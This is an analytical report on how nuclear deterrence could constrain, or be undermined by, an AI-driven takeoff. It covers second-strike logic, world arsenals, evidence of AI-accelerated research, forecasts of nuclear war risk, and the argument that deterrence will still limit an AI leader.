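# Nuclear war risk and the course of AI-driven change

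## Nuclear deterrence and the three ways it bears on AI-driven change

Nuclear deterrence means preventing a rival from acting by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, the two leaders in AI development. If AI makes one state far stronger than the rest within a few years, its nuclear-armed rivals will still be able to destroy its cities, unless AI also removes that ability. This raises three questions: how far nuclear weapons would restrain a state with superior AI, whether a state's approach to such superiority could start a war, and how a war would affect AI.

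### A first strike and the answer to it

Two hypothetical states, A and B, have identical forces. Each has 100 missiles in silos (hardened underground shafts) and 50 on mobile launchers (trucks that move about). Every land missile carries one warhead. Each state also has four submarines with 40 warheads apiece, and two of them are at sea on any given day. That makes 310 warheads a side. The numbers are invented, though 40 warheads is roughly what Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate for the one British submarine on patrol.

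Suppose that A attacks first and aims at B's weapons rather than its cities. Strategists call this kind of targeting counterforce. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they can be used. B's launchers are hard to destroy for different reasons. A knows where the silos are because they never move, but destroying one takes close to a direct hit, and B can fire the missiles inside quickly. Trucks and submarines are fragile but hard to find, because trucks shelter under bridges and in tunnels, and seawater blocks radar.

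Suppose A's attack goes very well and destroys 95 silos, 40 trucks, both submarines in port and one of the two at sea, or 255 of B's 310 warheads. B has 55 left, 40 of them on a single submarine, and can fire them at A's largest cities. B's ability to absorb the attack and still retaliate with devastating force is called a second-strike capability. When both sides have one, attacking first is suicidal, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. The size of the arsenals matters much less than one might expect, because even if A had owned 3,000 warheads, the submarine it missed would have done the same damage.

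A might try to deal with B's remaining 55 warheads by other means. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a state can undermine a rival's second strike in three ways: by destroying the whole arsenal, by disabling nuclear command and control (the people, sensors, networks and procedures a government uses to decide on and order a launch), or by building missile defences good enough to stop what survives. A can combine these methods, since it need not find every warhead on the ground if it can shoot down the rest. But even interceptors that stopped nine warheads in ten would let five or six of the 55 through.

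If B's satellites and radars detect A's missiles in flight, B can fire its silo missiles before A's warheads hit the silos. This is called launch on warning. B is most tempted to do this when A's missiles carry several warheads that can each hit a different target. According to Kristensen and Korda, one such missile can destroy up to ten silos, so ten of them could threaten all of B's.

Launch on warning leaves very little time to decide. The US Defense Department believes that China's satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) estimates that a missile fired from a submarine on a flattened path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. With timings like these, a leader might have six minutes to judge whether the alarm is real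 and send an order. Russia and the United States guard against false alarms by authorising a launch only if two independent detection methods agree, and China appears to be building a similar system.

### The nine arsenals

Kristensen and Korda, who make the annual count for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), put the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles and available for use. The rest were retired and awaiting dismantling, and nearly all of them belonged to Russia and the United States. About 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert, almost all of them Russian or American.

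| State | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Main means of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | Silo and mobile missiles, 13 submarines, bombers |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 400 silo missiles, 14 submarines, bombers |
| China | 34 | 620 | Silo and mobile missiles, 6 submarines, bombers |
| France | 280 | 290 | 4 submarines, aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 4 submarines |
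| India | 12 | 190 | Land missiles, aircraft, a small submarine force |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | Land missiles, aircraft |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | Land missiles, aircraft, possibly submarines |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | Land missiles |

All of these figures are estimates, and they have become harder to check since February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired and a source of official data was lost. The world total has fallen from a peak of about 70,300 warheads in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, 2025), but it now falls only because Russia and the United States are dismantling weapons they had already retired. Usable stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads in the year to January 2026. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, though even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about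 a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile today, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

For a state that fears a first strike, the mix of launchers matters more than the total. The United States has no mobile launchers on land, because the public would not have tolerated nuclear missiles on the highways. It relies heavily on its submarines, which carry about 970 deployed warheads, compared with 400 in silos. Britain relies on submarines alone and always keeps at least one at sea. Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its launchers. China has long stored most of its warheads this way too. Kristensen and Korda list 34 Chinese warheads as deployed, but this is a guess that they hedge heavily. North Korea has tested intercontinental missiles, but no public evidence shows that it has a working warhead for one. The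 nine nuclear-armed states therefore differ greatly in how much protection their arsenals give them against a much stronger enemy.

### AI takeoff and the pace of AI in late 2026

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI automates research and greatly speeds up technological progress, including in weapons. It might begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work, and go on to superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The AI leader is the state with the most capable AI and the means to use it at scale. A takeoff might give that state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes the extreme case, in which an actor gets so far ahead that it takes effective control of the world and nobody can retaliate. By that definition,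 a country that outproduces everyone else but cannot risk a war with Russia has a large lead but not a decisive strategic advantage.

Evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development grew stronger in the autumn of 2026, though much of it comes from one company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already reported in June that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How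 is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. But 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successor without people) explains that METR's range for the true speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3 times, that it covers tasks that are easy to measure, and that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. Humans still direct the work, and METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training. Anthropic calls RSI neither present nor inevitable. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes the study as a sign that RSI may be less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

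Faster AI research would not immediately give a country a stronger army. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who notes that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and that a state's capacity to absorb a technology often matters more than having invented it. The article also presents the opposite as a serious possibility, with a superintelligent system overriding cyber defences and disabling an enemy's command networks. Much of the nuclear question depends on which is closer to the truth, because a government can build more submarines with ten years' notice but probably not with ten months'.

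### Three senses of constraint

Nuclear weapons might constrain the course of AI-driven change in three separate senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Nuclear weapons may limit what an AI leader can impose on others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who appeared with Lalwani on 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the US and Russia. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and US conventional forces are far superior, yet the US cannot force some things on Russia, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war over issues it cares about enough, such as its territory or the survival of its regime. By this reasoning, the limit would remain even if an AI boom widened the gap several times over, so long as Russia could still retaliate. The limit applies to core interests, however. The leader could still grow richer and press its rivals on lesser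 matters, and the limit doesn't protect a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor a dependable ally with them.

Nuclear weapons may also make some paths of AI-driven change dangerous, wherever those paths lead. Suppose that A's AI programme will let it find all of B's trucks and submarines in five years' time. Until then, B can still use all 310 of its warheads. Both governments might prefer a bargain in which A promises never to exploit its coming advantage, but the bargain fails because A cannot guarantee that it will keep the promise once it is stronger. This commitment problem gives B a reason to consider a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. An open race, in which no promises are in force and each side watches for signs that the other is pulling far ahead, exposes both to this risk, while a slower or shared advance might avoid it.

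B might also be mistaken about A's programme and behave in the same way. Pimpale expects that major powers will have reason to enlarge their arsenals, shorten decision times and rely more on launch on warning even if they merely believe that their deterrents are weakening. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* likewise treats beliefs about technological progress as affecting how much risk countries will accept when they put AI into nuclear systems.

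A nuclear war could interrupt or redirect AI development. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* gives little weight to the idea that it would at least halt a reckless race, because many people and most technological progress would survive, and the surviving powers, more fearful and hostile than before, would have greater incentives to rush for powerful AI. These are first impressions from a closing note and are not based on a model of the damage.

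The limit on the leader and the danger along the way both depend on second-strike capability. If B is confident that its submarines would survive a first strike, A cannot dictate to it and B has little reason to attack early. If A will soon be able to track those submarines, the limit will eventually disappear, and the danger is greatest in the years just before it does. The effect of a war on AI is a separate matter that arises only if deterrence fails, which is fairly unlikely in any one year at present, according to the same essay. That effect would depend on what is destroyed and who survives.

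Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether AGI will break the arrangement that kept the superpowers from fighting each other. There are four competing views on this question and the related dangers. Lalwani and Winter-Levy lean towards the view that deterrence will hold and will continue to limit even a very powerful state that leads in AI. Pimpale takes the opposite view, that a large enough lead in AI could let one state disarm its nuclear rivals. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* presents a third view, that fear of losing the AI race could start a war before anyone has won the race. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) presents a fourth, that the danger is already present in warning and command because armed forces are adding AI to the systems that would inform a decision to launch.

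## How likely a nuclear war is, and how it could begin

A nuclear war between great powers could begin in four ways. A conventional war could escalate, a government could decide to strike first, a government could retaliate against an attack it wrongly believes is under way, or someone could set off a weapon without orders from the leadership. No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so analysts can't estimate the likelihood by counting past cases. They rely instead on how long the peace has lasted, incidents that might have ended it, and the judgement of experts and experienced forecasters.

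### The routes to war

A nuclear war could begin through escalation, when the side losing a conventional war, such as one over Ukraine or Taiwan, turns to nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's reporting that in autumn 2022 US intelligence agencies saw a 50 per cent chance of Vladimir Putin ordering the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The encirclement never happened, so the estimate was never tested.

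For a study, Carnegie held three workshops in 2024 with 36 experts on US crises with North Korea, Russia and China. The participants generally thought that an adversary's first nuclear detonation would be a test or a demonstration of resolve, and that the United States would probably not respond with a nuclear weapon. Those at the China workshop thought a threat to the regime, such as losing a war over Taiwan, was especially likely to drive escalation.

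A deliberate first strike makes little sense while the victim can retaliate. But in a crisis, a government that expects to lose its nuclear forces to an enemy attack may prefer to use them while it still has them. Some of Carnegie's participants gave this as a reason an adversary might strike a US state. They disagreed about whether a conventional attack on the adversary's nuclear weapons would be enough to provoke such a strike. If so, this route is hard to separate from escalation, because both begin with a conventional war.

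False alarms are most dangerous when a state relies on launch on warning. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. AI in warning systems could make such errors more or less common. Unauthorised use happens without a leader's decision, when a crew or commander acts alone or a safeguard fails and a weapon explodes.

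*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the main forecasting survey, sorts detonations by a scheme from Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013). A detonation is "inadvertent" if a state fires because it wrongly believes it is under attack, "accidental" if a weapon explodes without direction from leaders, and "deliberate" if a government orders it with an accurate picture of the situation. The deliberate category is broad, since it includes both a surprise attack in peacetime and a single warhead fired by a losing army.

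### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The simplest way to turn that fact into a probability is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next trial at (s + 1) / (n + 2). With no nuclear war in 81 years, the chance for the coming year is 1/83, or 1.2 per cent. The same reasoning gives a 19 per cent chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 19 years.

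The rule assumes even odds of a nuclear war in the first year, because s and n are both zero before there is any evidence, and the formula then gives one half. Anyone who thought in 1945 that such a war was unlikely in any given year should now have an estimate well below 1.2 per cent.

Another calculation needs no starting assumption of that sort. If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, p, then the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − p)^81. That falls to 5 per cent when p is 3.6 per cent, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly risk. (Dividing three by the number of years, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives almost the same answer.) The record is therefore evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent, but it is of little use for choosing between lower rates. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 82 per cent at a yearly risk of 0.25 per cent, and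 96 per cent at 0.05 per cent. Someone who thought those two rates equally likely in 1945 would now favour the lower one by odds of only about 1.2 to 1.

People also disagree about how to count the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 forecasters working in teams. Most of those who discussed the historical rate put it at zero, because the bombings killed too few people to meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. Others counted one or two hostile uses, and some set 1945 aside as a product of the world war. If the bombings count as a single event in 82 years, the rule of succession gives 2.4 per cent, twice the earlier figure. There are good reasons to leave them out. Japan could not retaliate, and Carnegie adds that Japan did not know nuclear weapons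 existed and so could not have surrendered for fear of them.

Survivorship bias is a further worry. A war that killed everyone would leave no one to record it, so the nuclear peace so far is weak evidence that such a war is unlikely. The problem is much smaller for a war that killed 10 million people, or even a billion, because historians would survive to write about it.

### Near misses and fault trees

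Some years of peace came close to nuclear war, but the length of the peace doesn't reflect this. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler tried to account for these close calls by building a fault tree for inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. A fault tree breaks a disaster into the failures that must occur together. The analyst estimates the probability of each failure and multiplies the probabilities.

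As an invented example, suppose that a serious false alarm occurs once every five years, and that one in ten coincides with a crisis in which leaders half expect an attack. One in ten of those gets past the check against a second type of sensor, and the leader then orders a launch one time in five. The yearly risk is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.04 per cent. If each of the four numbers should have been three times as high, an easy mistake to make with so little data, the yearly risk is 3.2 per cent, almost as high as the upper bound from the historical record.

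The branches may also depend on one another. During a crisis, armed forces move more and set off more alarms, and leaders are more willing to believe them. An analyst who multiplies peacetime averages will miss this dependence and underestimate the risk.

*A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) extended the approach to 14 scenarios and compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war. These incidents alone cannot settle the probability. Sixty incidents without a war give an upper bound of about 5 per cent on the average chance that an incident becomes a war. But there was nearly one incident a year, so this bound is no tighter than the one from counting years without a nuclear war. Learning more requires judging how close each incident came to war, and the evidence can be read in opposite ways. Petrov's decision could mean that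 the world depended on one man's good sense, or that the system included people whose job was to catch such errors. Forecasters in the tournament who tried to assign a probability to each near miss found this very subjective, and some pointed out that governments may still be keeping other near misses secret.

Rethink Priorities, a research group, combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters to estimate the annual chance of nuclear war at about 1.1 per cent for any nuclear war and 0.38 per cent for one between the United States and Russia. The first figure is close to the rule of succession's 1.2 per cent, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates draw on the same history.

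### What experts and superforecasters expect

The survey by Williams and colleagues, for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, is the largest of its kind. In spring 2024, 110 experts on nuclear weapons and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, defined as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within a five-year period. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The experts needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Separately, 401 members of the American public answered a shorter version.

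| Group | Median chance by 2045 | Middle half of answers | Rough yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 401 members of the public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5% |

The last column gives the yearly risk, assuming it is the same in each of about 20 years. If the total chance is P, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/20), or about P/20 when P is small.

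Forecasters who gave high probabilities pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those who gave low ones argued that deterrence had worked since 1945 and that most leaders were rational. Some of them added that killing 10 million people would take a large nuclear exchange against major cities. This helps explain why the survey's yearly rates are lower than those from the historical record, which cover nuclear wars of any size.

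An article based on the survey gives the same medians, according to the abstract in Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025). Because it uses the same 2024 answers, it doesn't show whether the risk has changed since then.

Williams and colleagues also asked how likely various events were before 2030 and how much each would change the forecast of a catastrophe by 2045.

| Event before 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: risk multiplied by | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by |
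|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate detonation | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Inadvertent detonation | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| Accidental detonation | 1% | 1 | 0.05% | 1 |
| 500 deaths in fighting between Russia and the US | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 500 deaths between Russia and another NATO state | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| 500 deaths between China and the US | 10% | 1.8 | 6% | 2 |
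| 500 deaths between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |

Both groups give most weight to conventional war. Multiplying an event's chance by its effect on the risk gives the share of catastrophes that the event would precede. Using the experts' medians, an invasion of Taiwan would precede 58 per cent of catastrophes, and fighting between Russia and a NATO member other than the United States would precede 30 per cent. These shares can overlap. They also don't mean that the invasion would cause the catastrophe, since a world in which China invades Taiwan may be more dangerous for other reasons.

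These figures are also less precise than they look. The multiplier for Taiwan comes from only 36 experts, and the middle half of their answers ran from 1 (no effect) to 5.5. When the survey asked directly which rivalry would be the main cause of a catastrophe, the median expert gave China and the United States 10 to 15 per cent, depending on the expert's speciality, and Russia and NATO 20 to 25 per cent. The averages for the whole group put Russia and NATO first, with the risk spread fairly evenly across the other rivalries. These answers are hard to reconcile with 58 per cent of catastrophes following an invasion of Taiwan, unless the invasion is mostly a sign of a more violent world.

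Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the likelihood of a detonation differ by a factor of two for deliberate detonation, 13 for inadvertent detonation and 20 for accidental detonation. Much of their disagreement therefore concerns the chance that warning systems and safeguards will fail. An accidental detonation wouldn't change the median participant's forecast of a catastrophe. About 15 per cent of participants would lower theirs, some because they think the accident would shock governments into action.

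The median survey participant would not change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect by 2030, even though second-strike capability depends heavily on these submarines and many writers on AI and deterrence worry about such a change. Perhaps the participants expected countermeasures, or thought that a modest gain in detection would leave enough submarines hidden.

### Forecasts for a war over Taiwan

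In *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Hu, Kamel and Story (2025) used two expert workshops to estimate a 1.3 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030. The estimate rises to 3.4 per cent if the United States places nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific and falls to 1.1 per cent if it doesn't. They put the chance of a large military campaign across the Taiwan Strait at 11 per cent, well below the 25 per cent that Williams and colleagues found for an invasion. The two studies used different experts and definitions, but the gap is large for an event only a few years away.

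In Hu and colleagues' model, if China took control of Taiwan, the chance of an American nuclear deployment would rise to 38 per cent and the chance of a nuclear exchange to 2 per cent. The chance of an exchange is 3.4 per cent with a deployment and 1.1 per cent without one, and weighting these by the chance of deployment gives almost exactly 2 per cent. A war over Taiwan therefore appears to raise the nuclear risk in this model only by making an American deployment more likely. The 2 per cent estimate is probably too low, because a real war could turn nuclear without any new deployment, for instance if China were losing or if American missiles hit its nuclear bases. Hu and colleagues conclude that deployment amplifies the risk more than any other factor, but the structure of their model partly guarantees that result. They also treat each crisis separately, although a war over Taiwan could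 coincide with one in Korea.

### How far to trust the forecasts

The 2022 tournament used a higher threshold than Williams and colleagues did: nuclear weapons killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median probability of this happening by 2050 was 3.4 per cent among 13 nuclear experts and 1.83 per cent among 88 superforecasters, rising to 8 and 4 per cent by 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts, even though the tournament gave forecasters reasons to persuade one another.

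The 2022 superforecasters' estimate is hard to reconcile with the 2024 survey. The 2022 group put the yearly risk of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, at about 0.06 per cent. The 2024 group put the yearly risk of one that kills 10 million at 0.05 per cent. The smaller toll should be the more likely one, because any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million. The difference between the estimates is slight, and the groups answered two years apart, but the lack of the expected gap suggests that neither figure is exact enough to support fine comparisons.

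Small samples are another problem. Only four nuclear experts in the tournament forecast the chance of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by 2030, so their median of 4.5 per cent is weak evidence. The 2024 survey had 110 experts, but most worked in universities and think tanks, and very few came from Eastern Europe, East Asia or the Middle East.

Carnegie's workshops show why competent people's estimates can differ so widely. Each scenario began with 25 deaths in 2029, and each participant estimated the chance of reaching each of five further thresholds from the one before: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on a US state. If someone gives every step a 10 per cent chance, the probability of an attack on a US state is 1 in 100,000, but at 1 per cent per step it falls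 to 1 in 10 billion. In one of the China scenarios, participants' estimates for that last threshold differed by 20 orders of magnitude.

Most participants said that escalation was hard to predict, yet on average they gave a probability of 70 to 75 per cent to a single path, assuming the crisis ended in an attack on a US state. They disagreed about which path was most likely, with five to eight different favourites in each scenario. Their field of expertise made no difference to how likely they thought escalation was. In about two-thirds of cases, participants' estimates implied that a nuclear war was more likely to stop after the adversary's first regional use of nuclear weapons than to go on to an exchange or an attack on a US state.

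Nobody can check these forecasts the way weather forecasters check theirs, by making thousands of predictions and seeing how often it rains after a forecast of 30 per cent. Superforecasters have good records, but most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions with horizons of one to six months, so preferring their 1 per cent to the experts' 5 per cent requires a long extrapolation. Williams and colleagues recount that 79 specialists in the 2005 Lugar Survey gave a median estimate of 20 per cent for a nuclear attack somewhere in the world in the next ten years. No attack occurred, but this is only mild evidence that such experts overestimate the risk, because an event with a 20 per cent chance fails to happen four times in five.

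Williams and colleagues tried an indirect test by asking participants to guess the experts' median forecast. The third of experts who guessed worst gave a median forecast of 25 per cent for a catastrophe, while the best third gave 2 per cent. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone who believes the risk is 25 per cent will naturally guess too high. This weakens the case for using the result to discount the gloomiest experts, which would bring the group closer to the superforecasters. On other questions in the survey, the experts who best predicted their colleagues' answers gave higher forecasts of catastrophe than those who predicted them worst.

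Some sceptics think that all such surveys exaggerate the worst outcomes. Very deadly wars are rare, and curves fitted to the death tolls of past wars suggest an extremely small chance of a war that kills a large part of humanity. People also handle small probabilities badly. In the tournament's public survey, the median chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity was 4 per cent by 2030 and 10 per cent by 2100, which implies a much lower yearly risk after 2030 than before it. The experts and superforecasters did not make this mistake, and their yearly rates are nearly the same for all three dates.

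The curve is limited because it describes wars fought without nuclear weapons on both sides. Suppose a model puts the risk at practically zero, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is wrong and the true risk is 1 per cent. The sensible estimate is then about 0.1 per cent. This doesn't show that the surveys are right, but it does mean that a model alone can't justify treating the risk as negligible. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war are highly uncertain, and any forecast of deaths has to combine the two.

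Using the median matters for the same reason. A quarter of the experts gave 18.5 per cent or more, so the group's mean must be above 6 per cent even if everyone else gave the lowest answer their quarter allows. The real mean is probably much higher. The median fairly represents a typical expert's view, but someone who thinks the most pessimistic quarter might be right should use a larger number.

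### What a takeoff would do to the yearly rate

All of these forecasts concern the world as the participants imagined it, and an AI takeoff could raise or lower the risk. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* starts from ignorance and supposes that a takeoff is equally likely to multiply or divide the yearly risk by ten, which would make the risk higher on average.

| | Experts' rate | Superforecasters' rate |
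|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk without a takeoff | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Risk over ten years without a takeoff | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Risk over ten years at ten times the rate | 22% | 4.9% |
| Risk over ten years at a tenth of the rate | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Average of the two takeoff cases | 11% | 2.5% |

With either starting rate, the average risk over the decade rises four- to fivefold, because a low risk can rise much further than it can fall. On the experts' figures, a takeoff that made the world safer would lower the risk by about two percentage points, while one that made it more dangerous would raise it by about 20. The average yearly rate would stay the same only if a takeoff were ten times as likely to reduce the risk as to increase it.

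The result depends heavily on the size of the change. At even odds, a takeoff that either multiplies or divides the risk by three raises the average yearly rate by two-thirds, while a factor of two raises it by a quarter. The essay offers no evidence for a factor of ten and presents it only as a first guess. It argues that the risk is more likely to rise than to fall, mainly because rapid change worsens the commitment problem and leaves each side less sure of the other's strength. It also predicts that the danger will grow before governments have AI tools they trust to reduce it. If that is right, the even odds in the table are too optimistic, though the factor of ten may still be too large.

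Adjusting the experts' estimate for AI could count AI's effect twice, because the estimate may already include it. Some of the experts behind the 5 per cent mentioned new military technologies, and the tournament's forecasters named transformative AI as a source of uncertainty about nuclear risk. If an expert's yearly rate of 0.25 per cent was already an average of the two takeoff cases, the rate without a takeoff would be about 0.05 per cent, and multiplying 0.25 by five would be double counting. By chance, 0.05 per cent is also the superforecasters' rate, but nothing in the survey suggests that AI explains the gap between the groups. The survey does not separate futures with a takeoff from futures without one, so nobody can say how much of the 5 per cent is due to AI. Participants also answered in 2024, when many probably expected slower progress than has since occurred.

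A constant yearly rate describes a period of rapid change poorly. A 5 per cent risk by 2045 could mean 0.25 per cent in each of 20 years, or 0.05 per cent in 18 of those years and 2.1 per cent in each of the other two, when one state was about to gain a decisive lead and its rivals knew it. The danger has also been uneven in the past, though forecasters do not always raise their estimates much in a crisis. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* reports that a team of professional forecasters put the risk of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent, about the same as their figure for a typical year of the Cold War. For a government deciding how to behave during a takeoff, the useful number is the risk in the worst two or three years, which no survey has yet estimated.

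## The view that deterrence will hold and limit an AI leader

Winter-Levy and Lalwani set out this view in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* and at greater length in their interview with 80,000 Hours. They expect AI to make the leading countries richer and better armed, but think taking away a rival's ability to retaliate is harder than it may sound.

### Why resolve counts for more than wealth

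The argument rests on Cold War theory, especially the work of the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis. When two states can destroy each other, neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because doing so would be suicide. But either can make a war more likely, for instance by putting its forces on alert, and then wait for the other to give in. The side willing to run the greater risk wins. Winter-Levy calls this a balance of nerves rather than a balance of power.

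Suppose a state would gain V by winning a dispute, lose W in a nuclear war, and neither gain nor lose by giving in. If it stands firm, it faces a probability r of war and otherwise wins. Standing firm is better than giving in only if (1 − r)V is greater than rW, so r must be below V / (V + W).

Suppose A, a rich state, tries to force a change of government on B, a poor one, and a nuclear war would mean a loss of 100 for each. The change is worth 1 to A, so A will tolerate a risk of about 1 per cent. B's leaders value their survival at 50, so they will tolerate 33 per cent. A gives in first, regardless of its wealth. If the dispute were over a tariff worth 1 to A and 0.1 to B, B would give in first. A's power to coerce B therefore stops somewhere short of taking its territory or ending its regime.

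This is the logic behind Winter-Levy's example of limited American leverage over Russia. He also points out that the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic output and still can't make it do much against its will. The Korean case is weaker evidence than it looks, because nuclear weapons aren't North Korea's only protection. Its artillery can reach Seoul, China has an interest in keeping the regime alive, and nobody invaded in the decades before its first nuclear test in 2006.

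### Three ways to undo a second strike

AI could raise the ceiling by reducing W, the damage A would suffer in a war. In the example, W would have to fall from 100 to 2 before A was as willing as B to run risks. Lalwani's three methods are all ways to reduce W.

A could try to destroy B's whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. In the earlier example, B had 50 missile trucks and two submarines at sea. If A had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 59 per cent chance of destroying all 52. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.98 per cent chance of destroying each one.

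A could instead stop B's leaders from ordering a launch. The American command network includes satellites, radars, command posts and communications links. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in it, and the Modern War Institute counts more than 250. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground and would survive a direct hit, so better intelligence about them is of little use. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible route, partly because they needn't succeed for long. A delay of a few hours might give A time to hunt down the trucks and submarines. But A would probably have to break into B's networks beforehand and stay there, and B might discover the intrusion and retaliate. Silencing B's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he or she concludes that a nuclear attack has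 destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

The last method is to shoot down the missiles B launches. Interceptors have less than 30 minutes to hit objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and must tell warheads from decoys that cost far less than an interceptor. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even if a defense stopped every missile, a state could still smuggle a bomb into a port or use a nuclear-armed torpedo. Russia is developing one, Poseidon, with a claimed range of thousands of miles.

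A needs either any one method to work completely or all three to work very well on the same day. The interview's written summary, 80000_Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), considers a 95 per cent effective strike. Such a strike against today's stockpiles would leave China with 31 warheads and Russia with 220.

Winter-Levy describes a long dispute between most academic theorists, who hold that a strike that misses a tenth of the arsenal is no better than no strike at all, and supporters of "damage limitation", who think losing two cities is very different from losing 20. American policy has long favoured damage limitation. Judging by the formula, both sides seem partly right. If AI cut A's losses from 100 to 10, A would tolerate a 9 per cent risk of war where it once tolerated 1 per cent. It could then win a dispute worth 5 to B, which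 it would have lost before, but it would still give in before B in a dispute over B's survival.

### How much an AI's assurance is worth

Lalwani asks what the president would do if an AI system reported with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have to decide whether to believe it, and then whether to fire hundreds or thousands of warheads based on that belief.

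The United States couldn't rehearse the attack on China. It couldn't test a cyberattack on the real command network, because China might mistake the test for the start of a war. A simulation would be only as accurate as American knowledge of some of China's most secret systems.

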